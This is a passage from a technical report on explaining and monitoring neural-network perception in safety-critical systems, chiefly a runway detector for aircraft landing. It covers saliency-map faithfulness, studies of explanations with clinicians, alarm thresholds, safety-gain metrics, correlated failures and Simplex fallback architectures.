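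The coefficients of the formula show how much each patch contributed. More generally, the method chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here L measures how poorly g imitates the real model f near the image, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. A larger K makes the imitation more accurate but the explanation harder to read.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a model's answer among its inputs. Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.1 with both the runway's markings and its edges hidden, 0.5 with only the markings visible, 0.3 with only the edges visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The markings add 0.4 if they appear first and 0.6 if they appear second, for an average of 0.5. The edges add 0.2 or 0.4, for an average of 0.3. The two averages add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 image patches, there are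 more than a million combinations of hidden and visible patches, so the widely used SHAP software relies on approximations.

Concept-based methods explain a model's decisions using ideas that people recognise instead of pixels. In one such method, TCAV, a developer collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that do not. A linear classifier then finds the direction in the network's features that separates the two groups. If moving the features of zebra images in that direction usually raises the score for "zebra", the model is sensitive to stripes. The method can only test concepts that the developer has already thought of.

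### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what influenced the model's output and nothing else. Rudin argues that no separate explanation can be entirely faithful, since it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also points out that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical for the same photograph of a dog.

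In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that a useful saliency method should pass. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

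Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, and a runway team could do the same with its own.

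Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the maps reveal a shortcut that a model has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. One version of the data had a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. A second had it on half of each, so that it gave no clue to the answer, and a third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version did learn the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

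The team then measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 percent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had carried information during training explained at most 3 percent. The methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

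This matters for a runway detector because a runway's edges and markings are among the most conspicuous things in the image. A map that highlights them looks reassuring, but similar methods might highlight them even if the detector relies on the surrounding fields. The result is limited because Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the two methods that passed in 2018. They also ignored the signs of the values, which were the part of the Integrated Gradients maps that responded to randomisation.

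Shapley-based explanations also have problems. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's ratings of 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. For a simple linear classifier, the ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of each feature's effect on the output and close to none with its direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

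Researchers cannot check the maps against a correct answer because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, a person can label where an object is but not which evidence the network used. They instead delete the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), based on breast scans, warns that the result depends on the size of the deleted patches and on what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the various measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. A supplier's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little without a description of the test.

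### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation improves safety only if someone acts on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They first worked without AI and were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first stage, in percentage points:

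| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations for the biased model showed it used irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations still did much worse than they had on their own, so the explanations were not a dependable safeguard. The difference of 2.3 points between clinicians who saw explanations and those who did not was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not show that explanations did harm, and it does not rule out that they recovered more than half of the loss in performance.

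Simpler models may not help either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions. But visible workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

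A study of explanations in words had a more encouraging main result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis.

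The paper's figures on wrong advice do not support its conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed 30.4 percent of wrong diagnoses that came with such reasoning, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 percent of those without an explanation. Part of the improvement may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when the team kept only the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. A third format, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, was clearly risky because radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

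*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews 51 studies with clinicians. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the deliberately wrong predictions. The two designs that helped both differed from the usual heat map. One deliberately slowed the clinician down, and the other presented opposing arguments.

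Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, geneticists' confidence fell further after wrong predictions when they saw explanations, though this difference was highly uncertain.

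Differences in how easily people could check the answer may explain some of the disagreement. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. In clear daylight, a pilot can see at a glance whether a box drawn over the runway on the display fits. In haze, when the pilot most needs the system, the box is hard to check. Nearly all of these experiments also took place in medicine, where the reader usually has more time than a pilot on approach.

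Expertise does not remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers.

### Interpretable models or validated ones

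Rudin argues for building models that people can follow instead of explaining black boxes. She says such models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct faulty data and false assumptions. With an explained black box, engineers have to troubleshoot both the black box and the model that explains it.

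Marzyeh Ghassemi and other researchers in medical AI have argued that validation should come before explanation. *To explain or not to explain* sets out the reasoning: clinicians already use information from trustworthy sources without knowing exactly how it arose, so it matters more that a system's outputs are accurate and validated than that the system can explain them. Explanations may even be harmful if they give users a false sense of understanding, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

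Both positions have weaknesses for a camera-based system. Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Cima and colleagues set transparent models aside because they assume that these cannot perform well enough for their applications. They also examine a network that Rudin's group proposed for images, which compares each input with learned examples, and conclude that people still cannot follow its calculations because it contains an ordinary neural network. The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are evidence against the claim that transparency helps users, but weaker evidence against Rudin's main example, in which developers had time to study the model and improve the data.

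Validation supports trust only in conditions like those of the test, a limitation already seen with the confidence limit of 0.6. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models makes it harder to ensure that they work in new settings and harder for clinicians to combine their own judgement with the output. He compares explanation methods, reliance on a proven record and interpretability by design, and considers the last most promising.

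The last of the landing system's three stages needs only geometry, so it should not use a trained network. The detector has to be a network for now, and its safety argument should rest on measured performance. Saliency maps can still help developers look for shortcuts the detector has learned, but a map that shows no shortcuts is not evidence that there are none.

### What an engineer can do instead

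A team can measure how often a model fails in each slice of its data, such as dusk approaches or wet runways, even without knowing why it fails. These failure rates show where the model needs a monitor, which its overall error rate can hide. Cima and colleagues regard statistics on a model's failure cases as a form of explanation. They retell the story of a tank detector that had learned to recognize the time of day instead of tanks. Counting the tank and non-tank pictures taken at each hour would have exposed the flaw without a heat map.

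The weakness is that someone has to think of the right slices. Software can search through many slices, but some will then look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 5 percent everywhere, a slice of 30 images has about a 1.6 percent chance of containing five or more errors. Among 100 such slices, one or two will appear to have an error rate of about 17 percent or more. The team should check any suspicious slice on new images before building an alarm around it.

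Engineers can also derive the alarm from the hazard instead of the cause. Suppose a taxiway runs parallel to the runway 150 metres away, and satellite navigation is accurate to within 20 metres. The monitor could raise an alarm when the camera-based and satellite positions differ sideways by more than 50 metres. It would catch a box drawn on the taxiway whether the cause was low sun, snow or something nobody had considered. Engineers can trace this rule to the hazard analysis, and it remains valid when the supplier retrains the model.

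But the rule needs an independent measurement, and it can detect an error only after the error has reached the output. It would also miss an error of 40 metres, which is enough to put the aircraft beside a 45-metre-wide runway. Lowering the limit to 20 metres would cause false alarms whenever the satellite position was near the edge of its tolerance. If satellite navigation were precise enough to reveal every dangerous error, the aircraft might not need the camera.

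A monitor can also check for concepts that people recognise. Small classifiers could detect a runway's threshold markings, its painted number, two converging edges and a paved surface, and the monitor could reject a box that lacks any one of them. This restores part of a failure model, because engineers can test each classifier separately and tell an investigator which check failed. But the classifiers also make mistakes, and as with the four image properties, each added check adds false alarms. The monitor also checks what the image shows, which may differ from what the detector used.

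Where the obstacle is secrecy, the remedy belongs in the purchase contract:

| Contract term | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Access to confidence scores and, if possible, internal features | The buyer can fit monitors that need more than the final answer |
| The supplier's test data, or the right to run the buyer's own images without restriction | The buyer can measure errors in its own operating conditions |
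| An error profile that gives failures and image counts for each condition | The buyer can see that "no errors at dusk" came from 30 images and not 3,000 |
| Notice of every retraining, with a new error profile | The buyer knows when to test its monitors and limits again |

The right to run its own images through the model is probably the most valuable of these to the buyer, and it reveals little about the supplier's design. An error profile measured with the supplier's camera may be a poor guide to the model's errors with the buyer's camera. A supplier that will not hand over internal features may let an independent assessor examine them in confidence. Small buyers may have too little leverage to get even that, and Rudin doubts that anything short of public policy will outweigh the profit from secrecy.

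## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring the benefit

Most monitors produce a score, and the team must choose the value that triggers the alarm. Without a failure model to supply that value, the team has to count how many failures each candidate threshold catches and how many false alarms it raises.

### Trading missed errors against false alarms

Suppose a detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images, and a monitor rejects every output whose confidence is below a threshold:

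| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 300 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches 15 more errors but rejects 50 more correct outputs. This is worthwhile if a missed error is at least 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Raising it again to 0.9 catches another 15 errors but rejects another 240 correct outputs, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 16 times as harmful.

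The same reasoning applies to a single output. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, c_H the loss from a missed error and c_A the loss from a false alarm, the system should reject the output when p > c_A / (c_A + c_H). If the loss from a missed error is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, the system should reject any output with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

Alarm thresholds are hard to set because a false alarm can itself be dangerous. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

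Suppressing alarms has its own risks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because a faulty computer's commands never reached the fuel pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded that unit's alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

Where costs are measurable, a team can calculate how many false alarms it can afford. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did so for simulated robot arms that stop, reset and start again after an alarm. A correct alarm saves the rest of a doomed attempt, while a false one wastes a reset and a new attempt. The break-even false alarm rate is

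f* = p/(1 − p) × d · c · (T − t) / K,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures the monitor detects, c the cost per time step, T the average length of a failed attempt, t the average time of the alarm and K the extra cost of a false alarm.

Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately would reduce the combined loss of time and resets only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of otherwise successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned for a 5 percent false alarm rate, added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task compared with never intervening. The real monitors passed 61 of 75 conventional checks of detection and timing, but acting on their alarms did not reduce the combined loss in any of 15 comparisons with never intervening. That loss counts only time and resets, so far more false alarms might be justified for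 a robot that could injure someone.

The team must also convert the false-alarm rate per image into a rate per journey. At 15 images per second, a one-minute approach produces 900 images. If one correct output in 1,000 triggers a false alarm and the images are independent, 59 percent of approaches will have at least one false alarm. Successive images are similar, so the real figure will be lower, but still much higher than the rate per image. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that accumulates evidence against a learned safety condition. As long as the condition is valid, the probability of any alarm during the whole episode is at most a chosen value α.

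### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not guarantee that it is easy to find.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give an example with ODIN, a monitor based on softmax confidence. The classifier had learned from CIFAR-10 photographs. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar images would raise an alarm, then tried three collections of foreign images:

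| Foreign images | AUROC | Foreign images missed |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% |

An AUROC of almost 90 percent sounds respectable, yet the monitor accepted half of the house numbers.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that AUROC can stay the same between validation and test data while the best threshold moves. If haze lowers every confidence score by 0.15, the ranking is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 now also rejects outputs that would have scored between 0.7 and 0.85 in clear air.

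AUROC also does not account for how often the model is wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. If the model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, the monitor catches 180 errors and raises 40 false alarms. If the model is wrong on only one image in 1,000, the monitor raises more than 50 false alarms for every error it catches, although its AUROC is the same.

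### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that avoid these problems. In their simplest form, they need n labelled test images. Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, y the right answer, and m(x) = 1 if the monitor rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it:

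- Safety gain: SG = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard: RH = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost: AC = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

SG and RH add up to the model's error rate, e. The monitor catches a fraction SG/e of the errors and rejects a fraction AC/(1 − e) of the correct outputs. It rejects a fraction SG + AC of all images.

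This version treats all errors as equally dangerous. The general form gives each output a safety score and a mission score based on its consequences, so a team can count mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 as worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for 20. Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average safety score of a perfect model minus that of the monitored model, and availability cost is the average mission score lost by adding the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), by another group, uses the three measures for a driving monitor.

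The choice of score can change the verdict completely. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if boxes appeared implausibly. The team ran 53 simulations with various image faults and scored them in two ways:

| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
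|---|---|---|---|
| Images with detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when they were counted by image, with little downside. But 15 percent of the simulations would have ended in an accident without it, and it prevented only half of those accidents. It also reduced driving time by 80 percent, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

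For a drone making an emergency landing, a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. If the monitor rejects a good landing site and there is no other, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is. Guerin and colleagues measured a safety gain of 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately, but 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose.

### The runway experiment

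Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the three measures. They trained YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of a standard object detector, on runway images for 20 passes through the data. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images with one runway each, and none of its 79 runways had appeared in training.

The team counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false box. A box counted as correct only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7, which is stricter than the usual 0.5. The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. Some of those errors were probably boxes that lay on the runway but fitted it loosely, which is less dangerous than a box on a taxiway.

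The images then passed through the three monitors in order: the ODD monitor checked the landing cone, the OOD monitor checked four image properties, and the OMS monitor compared the detector's features with stored boxes. The first three columns of figures below are Dario and colleagues' results. The last three are calculations from their published table:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected per 1,000 | Errors that random rejection would catch per 1,000 | Error rate among accepted images |
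|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 205 | 41 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 191 | 39 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 106 | 21 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 349 | 70 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 277 | 56 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 273 | 55 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 408 | 82 | 17.7% |

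Together, the monitors catch 97 of the 202 errors in every 1,000 images, or almost half. But they reject 408 outputs in total, 311 of which are correct. Of the 592 outputs they accept, 105 are wrong, so the error rate among the outputs the aircraft would use falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent.

The residual hazard nearly halves mainly because the system uses far fewer images. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors did. Rejecting a random share r of the images gives a safety gain of r × e, and a useful monitor has to do clearly better than that.

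The OMS monitor beats chance, catching 40 errors compared with the 21 expected by chance. The ODD monitor catches 46 compared with 41, and the OOD monitor 41 compared with 39. With 2,212 images, those last two differences could easily be luck. In an earlier study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one.

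Adding the OOD monitor to the other two catches 23 more errors and rejects 108 more correct outputs. Errors make up 17.6 percent of these extra rejections, the same share as among all the images that the other two monitors had accepted, so on this test set the OOD monitor picked out errors no better than random selection would have. Adding it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but in that case it would also be worthwhile to reject all the remaining images and land without the camera. Using this OOD monitor is therefore justified only if it handles unusual images well.

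The ODD monitor should be judged more leniently. It should reject an image from outside the landing cone even if the detector happens to be right, since nobody has validated the detector there, yet the measure counts this as lost availability. Aircraft in normal service may also be outside the cone less often than in these test images. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

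### Corrupted images

In a second experiment, the team applied five kinds of corruption to the test images at three strengths each. The ODD monitor played no part because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude did not change. This table converts some of the published results into counts per 1,000 images:

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Errors OOD monitor catches | Correct outputs OOD monitor rejects | Errors OMS monitor catches | Errors OMS monitor would catch by chance |
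|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightening | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 183 |
| Medium defocus blur | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 88 |
| Heavy fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 50 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 66 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 108 |

Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor has a residual hazard of zero because it rejects every image. For every 1,000 images, it rejects 816 that the detector gets wrong and 184 that the detector gets right. Rejecting them all is sensible when the detector is wrong 82 percent of the time. It is harder to justify under medium defocus blur, where the detector is still right 58 percent of the time.

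The experiment shows that the OOD monitor can distinguish noisy images from clean ones, as it rejects only 191 of 1,000 clean images. The benefit depends on how common noise is. If one image in 1,000 is heavily noisy, rejecting it prevents less than one error per 1,000 images, and the monitor also rejects about 150 correct outputs among the rest. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because corruption is rare, but false alarms on clean images occur every day. However, a faulty camera could corrupt every image of one landing, and an average over many landings would hide how much the monitor helped on that one.

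The OMS monitor does worse than chance under heavy noise, catching 47 errors where random rejection would catch 108. A likely reason is that noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether, which leaves the monitor no bounding box to examine. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed this weakness.

### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

The hazard that remains in a monitored system is

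P(model wrong and monitor misses it) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor misses it | model wrong).

For the runway detector with all three monitors, this is 0.202 × 0.52 = 0.105. The second factor must be the miss rate on the errors this model makes. A miss rate measured on other images or another model can replace it only if the two are unrelated, and there are good reasons to expect that they are related.

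Littlewood and Rushby explain the problem for systems with two channels, where either channel can prevent an accident. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, it is tempting to claim that both fail together on one in a million. But some demands are harder than others, and a failure of the first channel suggests that the current demand is a hard one. The correct probability is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

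where p_A and p_B are the channels' failure probabilities, θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular demand, and Cov measures how far these rise and fall together.

Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10 percent of those and on no others, so each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two channels fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on 1 percent of them, or one demand in 10,000 overall. This is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the channels' overall failure rates. Low sun over a runway could be a hard demand, since glare can disturb both the detector and a monitor that looks at the same image.

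An exception may apply when a monitor is simple enough for engineers to argue that it probably contains no relevant fault. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and show that the probability of system failure is at most p_A × q, where p_A is the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. These probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the whole program and does not vary from one demand to the next. The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails whenever the main channel does. The team must still add an allowance for faults that affect both channels, such as a failure in a shared sensor.

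An ODD monitor that compares a position with fixed limits could be perfect at that narrow task, but a data-driven monitor cannot be, because the first error it misses proves that it is imperfect. Then q = 1, and the bound is the same as it would be without the monitor.

The dependence can also change when developers retrain the model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive a simulated car. A separate monitor used laser measurements to brake before a collision. The team ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the runs with it to see which crashes it would have prevented. Two of the versions show the effect:

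| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevents | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the extra training reduced crashes by 26 percent without the monitor but increased them by 18 percent with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too difficult for the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39 percent across four traffic settings.

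The simulated car crashed far more often than any real product would, and the result is meant as proof that this can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. It still shows that a safety case can't reuse a monitor's miss rate from one version of a model for the next. The team needs to test the model and monitor together after every retraining.

### How many errors a test needs

A monitor's miss rate can be measured only on images where the model is wrong. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of q or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q):

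| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed, with no miss | Images needed if the model is wrong on 20% | Images needed if the model is wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 145 | about 2,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 | about 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,000 | about 299,500 |

If the monitor misses a single error, the team needs 473 errors instead of 299 to show a miss rate below 1 percent. A better model makes fewer errors, so the team has to label more images to find enough of them.

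A team can produce errors faster by adding fog or noise, but these errors may be much easier for the monitor to catch. Dario and colleagues' out-of-distribution monitor caught 96 percent of errors in heavy fog and 20 percent on uncorrupted images. Results on artificial errors can therefore support a claim about the monitor's performance under the same kind of corruption, but not in ordinary operation.

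The three monitors caught 48 percent of the about 447 errors in the uncorrupted runway test. If the images were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 43 to 53 percent. But the images show only 79 runways, and images of the same runway are very similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The team can also test the whole system and count the errors that get through, which requires no assumption about dependence. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. By the same formula, demonstrating that probability takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, or as many landings if each demand is a complete landing.

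### Mistakes in tuning and testing

Tuning the threshold on the same kind of corruption used in the final test is a tempting mistake. Dang and colleagues measured its effect with 24 monitors and nine threats, including blur, unfamiliar objects and malicious changes to the image. They chose each threshold using one of four sets: ordinary images alone, or ordinary images plus examples of the threat to be tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

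The thresholds worked best when tuned on the same threat used to test them. In service, nobody knows which threat will come next, so these results are too optimistic. Adding examples of the eight other threats to the tuning data did not work as well. Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone when a team does not know which threats to expect. If a hazard analysis has identified a specific threat, such as fog, the team should include examples of it and limit its claim to that threat.

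Several other mistakes are common:

- **Choosing a new threshold for each test set.** With a threshold chosen specially for house numbers, ODIN missed 18.5 percent of them instead of 50.9 percent, but it also rejected 18.5 percent of familiar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise using one threshold for all test sets and choosing it on separate data.
- **Maximising F1 on data full of errors.** F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of errors caught). If 80 percent of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89. In 116 of Dang and colleagues' 864 initial runs, F1 led to a threshold that rejected every test image. They also tried the g-mean, √(recall × share of correct outputs accepted), which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.
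- **Weighing both kinds of mistake equally when a miss is far worse.** *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares an F1 threshold with a conformal one that guarantees recall. For an error monitor, a team could sort the scores of 99 known errors from most to least suspicious and set the threshold at the 95th. It would then catch a new error with at least 95 percent probability, provided the new error is exchangeable with the old ones. The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms.
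- **Comparing figures with different definitions.** Some papers call foreign images "positive" and others call them "negative". A "false positive rate" can therefore mean false alarms in one paper and missed foreign images in another.
- **Tuning and testing on images of the same runway.** The split by runway that Dario and colleagues used for training is needed for thresholds too.

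## Responding to an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the system stops using the suspect output, has a safer action available, and completes that action before the hazard causes harm. In the DLR drone tests, the monitors only marked results on the operator's video, so any protection depended on someone watching the video.

### The Simplex architecture

Automatic responses usually use the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor switches between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems while they run.

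In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting program that has a fast, unverified routine and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast routine reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast routine is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the final list is always correct.

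A steering or thrust command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. The monitor can instead check whether the simple controller could still recover the vehicle after carrying out the command. If so, the system carries it out. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

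In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied this to a neural network that balances a pendulum upright. They describe the pendulum's state by a vector x of two angles and their rates of change, and estimate the recoverable region as xᵀPx < 1, choosing the matrix P to make the region as large as possible without including unrecoverable states. When xᵀPx reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The network regains control only when xᵀPx drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

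One bad command could still carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region in a single step. The monitor would have to check the predicted next state instead of the current one to rule that out. Nesti and colleagues omitted this check because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious.

Designers also need evidence that the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the fallback's safety, so designers can use fallbacks too complex to verify beforehand.

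### The ASTM pattern for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, turns Simplex into a general pattern. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones. The pattern works as follows:

1. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for conflicts between sensors.
2. The complex function, such as a neural network, produces its output.
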